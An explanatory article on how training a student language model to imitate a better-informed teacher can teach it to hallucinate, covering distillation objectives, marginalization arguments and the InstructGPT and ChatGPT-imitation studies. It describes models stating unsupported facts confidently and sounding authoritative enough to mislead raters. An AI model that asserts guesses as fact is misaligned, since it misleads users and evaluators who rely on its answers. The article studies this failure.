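# Hallucination in language models trained to imitate more knowledgeable teachers

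## How a student model is trained on a teacher's answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Language models answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. A false statement of fact that a model presents as true is a *hallucination*. Hallucination has several causes, and one may be the way developers train models to answer questions. They collect many good answers and adjust the model until it gives similar ones. The answers come from a *teacher*, often a larger model or a human expert. The model in training, the *student*, may know far less. Researchers have suspected for years that this training teaches the student to assert facts it does not know.

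### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the log loss

Developers train a language model in stages. During *pretraining*, they adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may read as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

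Pretraining produces a *base model*, which already has most of the facts that the finished system will have but continues text rather than answering prompts. *Fine-tuning* trains this model further on a much smaller set of examples. For an assistant, each example is a prompt with a good answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which scores the model's whole responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

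Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning use the same measure of error, the *log loss*, or cross-entropy. At every position the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives 0.7, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The formula does not account for whether the text is true or whether the model had any basis for predicting it.

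When the same prompt has different continuations in the data, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match their frequencies. Suppose a question about the author of *Tom Sawyer* comes up many times, and half of the answers are "Mark Twain" and half "Samuel Clemens". If we treat each name as a single outcome, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.7. A model that gives Twain 0.99 and Clemens 0.01 has a very low loss on the Twain examples but a high loss on the Clemens examples, for an average of about 2.3.

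### Imitation, soft labels and on-policy distillation

The plainest way to learn from a teacher is *imitation*, which researchers also call behavior cloning. The teacher writes answers, and developers fine-tune the student with the log loss on that exact text. For a prompt *s* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σⱼ log *p*(*u*ⱼ | *s*, *u*₁ … *u*ⱼ₋₁),

where *p* is the student's probability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains the formula as a shortcut. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible answer, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so a single likely answer stands in for all of them. Imitation needs nothing except text. The teacher can therefore be a person, or a commercial model whose workings the developers never see.

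A sampled answer can hide how sure the teacher was. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, point out that standard practice samples one answer per prompt and discards the rest of the teacher's distribution. If the teacher's distribution is split between two dates, the student sees only one, stated flatly. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from an AI company, correctly describes sampled answers as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, because over many samples of the same prompt the student would see both dates in the right proportion. But when an obscure question appears only once in the training set, the student sees only one date.

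With *soft labels*, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens at each position, rather than a single sampled token. One pass over the *Tom Sawyer* question is therefore enough to teach the half-and-half split. The loss at each position is −Σₖ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), where *q* is the teacher's probability for token *k* and *p* is the student's. Developers can use soft labels only if they can read the teacher's token probabilities.

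In both kinds of training, the student learns from text it didn't write, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it wasn't trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, the worst-case total error from this drift grows with the square of the sequence's length, though Lambert cautions that for language models this result is an analogy, not a guarantee. Thinking Machines compares the student to a chess novice who watches a grandmaster play and sees superb moves, but in board positions the novice will rarely reach.

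In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point in the answer. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is −3.9 and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, the update makes the token more likely.

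Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried this method on small models that summarize, translate and solve arithmetic problems. The students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with the older methods. The teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system.

The teacher judges each token given what the student has already written, so it may barely penalize a false statement that follows from an earlier mistake. Thinking Machines describes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The larger teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalized the tokens that began the mistakes in the reasoning but barely penalized the false final answer, because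 it followed from that reasoning.

The teacher can be the student itself with a helpful hint added to its prompt. The company Cursor used this method to train its coding model Composer 2.5. Such a hint is *privileged context*, meaning information the teacher sees during training but the student won't have when it is deployed. All of these methods are forms of *distillation*, which is any training that moves a student's outputs toward a teacher's.

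Distillation is now routine. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia et al., 2025) calls fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs "common and effective". According to Lambert's textbook, machine-written answers have "largely won" over human ones as fine-tuning data, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The Alpaca dataset of 2023 held 52,000 prompts, and later public sets hold more than a million. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the use of distillation in training Gemma 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, among others.

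Some of these teachers know few facts that the student lacks. The overview observes that the teachers in newer multi-teacher recipes are usually copies of the same base model, each with extra training in one field such as mathematics or code. A gap in factual knowledge is more likely where a large model teaches a small one, as with Gemma 3 and Qwen3, or where a person writes the answers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also argues that imitation contributes less to final performance than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, though it remains a key step in fine-tuning.

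### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Distillation methods also differ in how they count a disagreement between teacher and student. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions *P* and *Q* is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) ln( *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) ).

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probability distributions is zero when the two are identical, and its value can change if they swap places. *Forward KL* puts the teacher first and weights each difference in log-probability by the teacher's probability, while *reverse KL* puts the student first and uses the student's probability as the weight.

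The *Tom Sawyer* question shows the difference. In the first row below, the teacher gives the correct answer Clemens half the time, and the student almost never does. In the second row, the teacher gives Twain nearly all its probability, while the student gives half its probability to Dickens, a wrong answer.

| Case | Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student omits an answer the teacher gives | Twain 0.5, Clemens 0.5 | Twain 0.99, Clemens 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
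| Student gives an answer the teacher avoids | Twain 0.99, Dickens 0.01 | Twain 0.5, Dickens 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes the student for giving very little probability to an answer the teacher would give. If the student's probability for Clemens fell to one in ten thousand, forward KL would rise to 3.9, and it would keep growing without limit as the probability approached zero. Reverse KL would never exceed 0.7 in this case, because it mainly penalizes the student for giving probability to answers the teacher would not give.

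Imitation and soft labels both minimize forward KL, because the average log loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's unpredictability, which the student cannot change. The student that favored Twain at 0.99 had a loss of about 2.3, and the minimum was 0.7. The difference is the 1.61 in the table. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL, because the token-by-token signal, added up and averaged over the student's own text, is the negative of reverse KL. But developers can choose which KL to minimize separately from whose text the student trains on. Agarwal and colleagues trained students on their own text with forward KL, reverse KL and mixtures of the two, and found that the best choice depended on the task.

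An example with only two answers makes reverse KL look more effective than it is, because any probability taken from the wrong answer must go to the right one. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the common version that scores only the token the student wrote. A correction lowers that token's score and raises the others, each in proportion to the probability the student already gave it, so a right answer that started near zero gains almost nothing. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, conclude that reverse KL barely penalizes a student for leaving out a fact it lacks, while forward KL penalizes it heavily.

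Forward KL has its own drawback when the student is too small to copy the teacher. Song and Zheng fit a single bell curve to a teacher distribution with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve across both peaks and puts substantial probability between them, where the teacher puts little, while minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and misses the other. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the stretching under forward KL can make a student produce text its teacher would almost never write, including hallucinations.

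### What it means for a model to know a fact

Researchers cannot yet look up a fact directly in a model's parameters, so they define what a model knows by its behavior. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) count a model as knowing the answer to a question if it produces that answer when prompted. A model can guess right by luck or miss a fact that it would produce under slightly different wording, so they ask each question many times, with varying examples in the prompt. An *unfamiliar fact* is one that the student could not produce before fine-tuning, even when asked several times. This definition is practical but a little rough, since a model might hold some trace of a fact that none of the prompts brings out.

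A person who writes training answers has only the question and their own knowledge to go on, so they can't tell what the student already knows. A teacher model has the same limitation, because its token probabilities describe its own certainty about the answer. The student's knowledge depends on its size and its pretraining data, and Tang and Yang remark that pretraining corpora are too vast for anyone to audit what a model already knows. Developers can find out only by questioning that particular student before choosing its training examples, and the results would not carry over to another student. Yet developers reuse the same published datasets for many models, so an answer that repeats what one student knows may be new to another.

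### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Inconsistency like this is a useful warning sign of hallucination, but it misses some cases, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat the same false answer every time.

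Only false statements about the world count as hallucinations here. If a user supplies a contract and the model's summary gets the deadline wrong, the model has been *unfaithful* to its source, whatever it knows about the world. Either failure can occur without the other, since a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats a falsehood, and an unfaithful one may happen to correct it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier surveys in separating factuality errors from faithfulness errors. Measuring hallucinations takes care because automatic graders often compare an answer with a list of accepted strings, and Terven and colleagues note that a correct answer missing from the list then looks like an error.

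*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. A model's confidence can be the probability it gives to its answer, a percentage it writes out in words, or the probability it puts on "True" when a developer asks whether a proposed answer is correct, and these three measures can differ. The *overconfidence gap*, a simple summary of miscalibration, is the mean stated confidence minus the accuracy. A model that averages 80 percent confidence and gets 60 percent of its answers right has a gap of 20 points. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be no help in deciding which answers to trust, as when a model gives 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time.

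*Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that always abstains never hallucinates but is useless, so researchers report both *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 10 of those 40 wrong has a coverage of 40 percent and a selective risk of 25 percent.

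## Why imitation rewards answers the student cannot support

When a student model knows less than its teacher, training it to reproduce the teacher's answers can reward it for answers its own knowledge does not support. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made this argument in a December 2021 post, with people as the teachers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument widely known in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The same month, Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied it to students that copy OpenAI's GPT models.

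### How the student fills in a missing fact

Suppose someone asks what year a small-town theater opened. The teacher knows and writes "It opened in 1911." The student has never come across this theater, so it estimates from similar ones, giving 1911 a probability of 0.5, 1923 0.3 and 1908 0.2.

Call the missing fact *h* and the text of the answer *x*. The student can expect the lowest loss if its probability for each possible answer is

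P(*x*) = Σₕ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*).

Here P(*h*) is the probability the student assigns to each year *h*, and P(*x* | *h*) is the probability that a teacher who knew the year was *h* would write *x*. Summing over every possible value of an unseen variable is called *marginalization*.

A teacher who knows that the year is 1911 writes "It opened in 1911", so the student gives that sentence a probability of 0.5, and gives the same sentence with 1923 or 1908 a probability of 0.3 or 0.2. No teacher who knows the year would write "I'm not sure when it opened", so for that answer P(*x* | *h*) is zero for every value of *h*, and the sum is zero too, even if fifty years were equally plausible. The student's uncertainty affects which year it names, but never makes it more likely to say that it is unsure.

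Gao pointed out that when the student writes its own answer by sampling from P(*x*), its answers come out in the same proportions as if it first drew a year from P(*h*) and then wrote what a teacher who had looked up that year would write. The student need not go through these steps internally. Three times in ten it will say that the theater opened in 1923, with as little hedging as a teacher who had checked.

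The information the student lacks can be common sense rather than facts about the world, as in Gao's example. A person with more common sense than the model seldom needs to ask a clarifying question, so a model that imitates them seldom asks either, and guesses at whatever it failed to understand. Developers could in theory prevent this by putting everything the teacher knows into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical because people rely on so much that they never write down, and because the student would give no sign that something had been left out and would guess instead.

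Two months before Gao's post, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the same calculation with a simple game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, though its real chance is one half. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was, and the model wrongly treats its own random choice the same way.

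A language model can treat its own guess as an established fact. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that isn't sure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text that the model continues, and in the training data a named author was usually the real one, so the model goes on to write about Maxwell as the established author. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would not solve the problem, because the model is already predicting its data correctly. That holds when the missing information appears nowhere in the training data. But many facts that a small student lacks are on the web, and a larger student may have learned them and not need to guess.

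### The Han Solo example

In his talk, Schulman pictured a pretrained network as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of connected facts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Fine-tuning then teaches the network a function that turns those facts into answers. Suppose a fine-tuning example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*. The network already has this fact, so it learns to answer from the graph. Suppose another example gives *Solo* as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and this fact is not in the graph. Training still pushes the network to give the answer, so it learns to answer whether or not it has the fact.

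Schulman also claimed that language models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions, though Gao's derivation doesn't depend on this. If models can do so, fine-tuning could teach a student to say "I don't know" whenever its estimate is low. But a teacher abstains because of gaps in the teacher's own knowledge. If the teacher keeps giving correct answers where the student's estimate is low, the student learns to disregard the estimate.

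Schulman expected the same problem when the teacher is a model. The recipe behind the Alpaca dataset trains a small network on answers from a much larger OpenAI model, and he predicted that the small network would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. When a user asks for a summary of a supplied text, everything the model needs is in the prompt, and when a user asks for a story, invention is welcome. If the student does not know the answer to a training question, it may memorize the question and its answer, which does no harm but little good. Or it may generalize from the example and learn to make things up.

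The essay's claim that this argument is provable is too strong. The marginalization sum applies only to a student that matches its teacher's distribution as closely as the student's knowledge allows. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real student, fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, mostly memorizes or mostly generalizes.

The essay then discusses the early 2023 trend of fine-tuning freely available base models on answers from OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning partly to make its models abstain when they did not know the answer. Goldberg expected models trained on those answers to learn to follow instructions but not when to abstain, because the base model probably knows different facts from the GPT model it imitates.

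### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a teacher gets 100 questions, answers 90 correctly and abstains on 10. The student knows 40 of the 90 answers and none of the other 10, so the teacher answered 50 of the 60 questions the student can't answer. Suppose also that the student can't tell from the wording which 50 they are.

The student copies the teacher best by answering each of these 60 questions with probability 50/60, or about 0.83. On average it then answers 50 and abstains on 10, as the teacher did. If 5 percent of its guesses are right, as they would be with twenty equally likely candidates for each answer, it gets 2.5 right and 47.5 wrong.

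| Student | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher | 42.5 | 47.5 | 10 | 90% | 53% |
| Abstains whenever it does not know | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 0% |

The loss shows how strongly training favors the first student. Counting only the choice between answering and abstaining on the 60 unknown questions, a student that answers with a probability of 5/6 has an average loss of about 0.45. An honest student that abstains with a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 3.8, because it gives answering a probability of only 0.01 and the teacher answers 50 of the questions. Uncertainty about which answer the teacher will give adds to each student's loss, but it adds the same amount for both if they would distribute their guesses in the same way.

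The log loss can also favor abstention. If the teacher knew exactly the 40 answers that the student knows and abstained on the other 60 questions, a student able to tell when it knows something would minimize its loss by doing the same. The 47.5 wrong answers occur because the teacher knows answers that the student does not.

The number of wrong answers also depends on how developers turn the probabilities into text. In the calculation above, the student samples its answers, but some systems choose the most probable token at every step. If all the teacher's answers begin with the same words, such as "It opened in", those words have a probability of 5/6, so the student always chooses them over "I don't know". It then attempts all 60 questions and gets 57 wrong. If the teacher's answers are bare years, each a single token, the 5/6 is split among twenty candidates with a probability of about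 0.04 each, while "I don't know" has 0.17. The student then abstains on all 60 and makes no mistakes, although its knowledge is the same. Assistants usually answer in full sentences, as in the first case, which leads to more mistakes.

### Calibrated probabilities and flat statements

The student in this example can be perfectly calibrated. When it answers, it gives each of twenty years a probability of 5 percent, and each is right 5 percent of the time. But its written answer doesn't include that probability, so a user who reads "It opened in 1923" cannot distinguish this answer by its wording from the 40 that the student knows. A developer who can read the token probabilities, or who asks the same question twenty times and compares the answers, can detect the uncertainty.

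Gao wrote that the imitation objective gives a model no incentive to be calibrated. This is true of the student's behavior, such as how often it states something as fact or asks for help, but too strong for its token probabilities, because log loss is lowest when they match the frequencies in the data.

This calibration is only to the teacher's text, so if the teacher has a year wrong, a well-calibrated student will lean toward the wrong year. It also becomes unreliable once the student has guessed. If the student has written "1923" and a later sentence mentions the opening year again, the student will give "1923" a probability close to 1, as it would if a teacher had written the first sentence. That probability shows only that the student is consistent with its earlier guess. *Privileged context* causes the same problem as a missing fact, with the teacher's hint taking the place of *h*.

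### Teachers that know less or calculate better

The student can also know things its teacher does not. Goldberg warns that a base model trained on GPT answers may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the GPT model did not know the answers.

Suppose the student in the worked example also knows the answers to 6 of the 10 questions on which the teacher abstained. It now knows 46 answers, of which the teacher gave only 40. If the student can't tell which 6 the teacher lacked, it copies the teacher best by abstaining on about 13 percent (6 in 46) of the questions it knows. On the 54 it doesn't know, it still makes 50 guesses, because the teacher answered 50 of them. It ends up with 42.5 right answers, 47.5 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, the same as before it knew the 6 extra answers.

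Gao considered it less dangerous for a model to know more than its human teacher than to know less, though knowing more can mislead developers about what the model can do. Such a model might collect information it has no use for and then discard it, making decisions no better than the person's. A student can have both problems if its teacher knows more than it does about some subjects and less about others.

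Giving the student all of the teacher's information would not always close the gap, because the teacher may be better at working things out. In Gao's example, the person and the model see the same arithmetic problems and can use a calculator for a small penalty. A person who is quick at mental arithmetic seldom uses it. A model that is poor at arithmetic but imitates this person will use the calculator just as seldom, and will write down products it cannot compute. A model that is good at arithmetic but imitates a slow person will use the calculator too often. In both cases the model has every number it needs. Philosophers call uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows *logical uncertainty*.

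### Whether fine-tuning simply teaches the fact

Some readers who commented on Goldberg's essay doubted that unfamiliar answers teach a model to make things up. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually adjusts parameters throughout the network, so it can change what the model knows as well as how it answers. After training on the Han Solo question, the model will give *Solo* a higher probability the next time, as intended. One commenter suggested that Schulman's argument applies only when developers adjust the last few layers and leave the model's stored knowledge unchanged. Another asked why adjusting only those layers would leave that knowledge unchanged.

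The objection is right about the question in the training set, and the essay itself allows that a student may memorize that question and its answer. The worry is about all the other questions, because fine-tuning sets are far too small to supply the missing facts for those. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, it took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. According to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI post that announced this work, fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already has and can teach it little that is new.

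Even a small fine-tuning set can thoroughly teach a model to answer confidently while teaching it very few of the facts it needs to support its answers. Each unfamiliar fact appears in only one or a few examples, and learning the title of a *Star Wars* film doesn't help the model answer a question about a theater. But all of these examples pair a question with a confident answer, so together they push the model toward answering confidently.

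Ouyang and colleagues' findings suggest that more training on the same examples would not help. They went through their supervised data sixteen times. After the first pass, the model's predictions of answers outside the training set were already getting worse, but the researchers continued because people preferred the results. A model that memorizes its training answers in this way may also lose the calibration that the log loss would otherwise give it. Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues later found that training on new or unfamiliar knowledge can encourage hallucination.

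### Why pretraining does not settle the matter

A related objection is that a model in pretraining must also predict a huge number of facts it doesn't yet know, under the same log loss. If predicting unknown facts taught models to make things up, pretraining ought to have done so long before fine-tuning. One commenter on Goldberg's essay took it as agreed that pretraining has no such effect, and concluded that fine-tuning the whole network wouldn't either.

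In a 2021 post, Gao describes prompting the base model GPT-3 as a form of imitation, with everyone who wrote the training text as the teacher, and gives the facts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 invent as examples of the problem. On this view, pretraining produces a model that guesses, and fine-tuning on a knowledgeable teacher's answers does not stop the guessing.

Fine-tuning, however, changes who the model sounds like. On the web, a question may be followed by an expert's answer, a wrong answer, an admission of ignorance, or more questions. In the marginalization sum, *h* now includes who is writing, and some of those writers admit ignorance, so "I'm not sure" has a probability above zero. A fine-tuning set written by one well-informed teacher contains almost no text from those other writers. The student learns that whoever replies to a question knows the answer, and the probability of admitting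 ignorance falls toward the teacher's own rate.

The objection is right that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same log loss. They differ in whose text the model predicts and in how people use the output. People treat an assistant's reply as a considered answer to their question, but few treat a base model's continuation of a web page that way.

### The InstructGPT result

The results hardest to reconcile with this argument came from OpenAI's own experiments. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained this supervised model further with reinforcement learning on people's rankings of its outputs to produce InstructGPT. If imitation teaches hallucination and reinforcement learning reduces it, the supervised model should have hallucinated more than InstructGPT, but it hallucinated less. OpenAI's post gives hallucination rates of 41.4 percent for GPT-3,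 7.8 percent for the supervised model and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT. The paper puts InstructGPT at 21 percent, which widens the gap. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed to the paper's chart of these results and asked for convincing evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes hallucinations.

The chart, however, measures *faithfulness* on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a passage, where the output should contain only information from the prompt. People marked whether each output made up information. The teacher and the student both have the passage, so the student is not missing any facts, and the argument does not predict that imitation will cause trouble. Goldberg calls supervised training very effective for tasks of this kind. The argument is about open questions, which made up 12.4 percent of the prompts in the data used for the rankings, but the hallucination rate does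 not cover them.

The chart also pools models of three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Another commenter checked the appendix, which charts each size separately, and reported that the supervised model beat InstructGPT on hallucination only at the largest size, and by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with the pooled gap of 9.4 points. If the three sizes counted equally, the supervised model's lead at the largest size would have to be at least 28 points. The small margin and the pooled gap would be more consistent if most of the ratings came from the largest model. Even when split by size, the results measure faithfulness rather than knowledge.

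The paper's results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that can lead models to repeat common myths, come closer. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of answers that were true, and the second is the percentage that were both true and informative.

| Model | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31 / 19 | 22 / 19 | 28 / 25 |
| Supervised | 32 / 27 | 44 / 25 | 52 / 27 |
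| Reinforcement learning | 55 / 52 | 59 / 57 | 76 / 75 |
| InstructGPT (reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in) | 30 / 29 | 48 / 46 | 71 / 69 |

At the largest size, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers from 28 to 52 percent, but the share of true and informative answers rose only from 25 to 27. Nearly all of the gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers. Reinforcement learning improved both numbers by a wide margin. When the prompt included sample questions and answers and an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest supervised model was truthful 85 percent of the time and InstructGPT 61 percent, but only 21 and 32 percent of their answers were both true and informative.

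These figures don't show that supervised fine-tuning makes a model less truthful than its base model or that it leaves a model unable to decline. They are also an imperfect test of the argument, because a model can repeat a myth it learned in pretraining even if no teacher knew more than it did. The argument compares the supervised student with a model that abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer, not with GPT-3, which doesn't do this. By that standard, a model that answers 48 percent of the questions falsely still falls far short.

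The InstructGPT experiment also does not show that reinforcement learning reliably fixes hallucination. Its reward came from people's rankings of answers. Schulman acknowledged, in the talk reported by The Decoder, that such rankings do not show how much better one answer is than another. The rankers also may not know enough to spot a false statement. Lin and colleagues observed that the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often leads to more false statements, and they traced causes to both stages.

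## What passes from teacher to student: style, skills and facts

By the argument above, a student that imitates a better-informed teacher should learn the teacher's way of answering much faster than it learns the facts behind the answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The first version, posted in May 2023 as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, summed up the findings as "style, not content". Later experiments that test facts and skills separately support part of that summary and contradict part of it.

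### Imitating ChatGPT broadly and on a single task

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish *broad imitation*, which aims to copy the teacher on everything people might ask it, from *targeted imitation* (they call it "local"), which aims to copy the teacher on one task, such as answering trivia questions. Broad imitation is harder because no dataset covers everything, so the student must behave as the teacher would on prompts unlike any in its training data.

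Data for broad imitation was easy to find in 2023 because people were posting their ChatGPT conversations online. The researchers gathered about 50,000 dialogues from the site ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published comparison of people and ChatGPT, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. For targeted imitation, they showed ChatGPT a few sample questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about Wikipedia topics, and had it write 6,000 more with answers. They also collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages. The students were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). The researchers fine-tuned them on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text.

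Crowdworkers judged about 70 percent of the 13-billion-parameter student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. For each of 255 new prompts, they compared a student's answer with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Three of the 71 crowdworkers rated each pair, and the majority decided.

On benchmarks, however, students trained by broad imitation did no better than their base models on factual questions, exam questions, programming and arithmetic, and on some of these they did worse. Adding more ChatGPT text did not help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and, for news summaries, a score for word overlap with a reference summary.

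| Model | Fine-tuning | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad imitation | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted imitation | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation made the students better at summarizing, where the article in the prompt supplies the facts, and worse at answering questions from memory. A larger base model raised scores on every benchmark. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly elicits knowledge already in the base model. The ChatGPT data was roughly a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus, and much of it contained few facts. In a hand-checked sample of 50 user requests from ShareGPT, 31 percent asked for a piece of writing and only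 16 percent were general questions.

### Why the raters missed the errors

The students had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. The researchers measured this by comparing each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column below compares ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own, which gives a rough idea of how high a perfect copy could score.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
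|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The authoritative tone was complete after 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in this comparison. List-making took longer to learn.

One example shows how this could fool a reader. The prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT correctly explained that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which makes learning more stable by estimating how good a situation is. Like ChatGPT's answer, the student's had an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary. But it stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues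 marked the student's answer as completely inaccurate.

A crowdworker who lacks training in the subject, or the time to look it up, can judge an answer by little besides its form. The researchers had already removed programming and non-English prompts because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem either. Its ratings followed the same trends, though it preferred ChatGPT slightly more often.

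*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of tone directly, by varying how assertively models were instructed to answer and comparing crowdworkers' judgments with experts'. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors and trusted assertive answers more. Less assertive instructions raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, and raters then found more problems with relevance and formatting. So a student that had learned to say when it didn't know might well have scored lower with Gudibande and colleagues' raters than one that answered confidently without knowing.

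The students did learn one kind of refusal. Training on more ChatGPT text made their output less toxic, because they learned to decline harmful requests as ChatGPT does. This fits the argument about missing information, since the student's prompt contains the harmful request but doesn't show what the teacher doesn't know.

### Other explanations for the benchmark scores

Gudibande and colleagues list some confounders. Test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate its lead over the imitation models. They tried only supervised fine-tuning, although developers could also use the teacher to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They also collected data in simple ways, and choosing the prompts more cleverly might have worked better.

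They also suspect that chatty training data conflicts with benchmarks that require short answers. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, so a model that has learned to write in paragraphs can lose points without losing any knowledge. This may explain some of the fall from 20 to 15.

The same doubt applies to the rise from 20 to 27 after targeted imitation. The benchmark's questions cover all of Wikipedia, and 6,000 new question-answer pairs can contain the answers to only a few of them. The student more likely learned to give short answers in the expected form, using facts that LLaMA already had. Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning as a way of extracting knowledge also points to this explanation. If so, the experiment showed that a base model's score can be at least several points lower than its knowledge allows, not that targeted imitation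 passes on facts.

The benchmarks do not measure how often the students hallucinated, since a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Only the tone measure and examples like the one about REINFORCE suggest that the students stated their wrong answers confidently.

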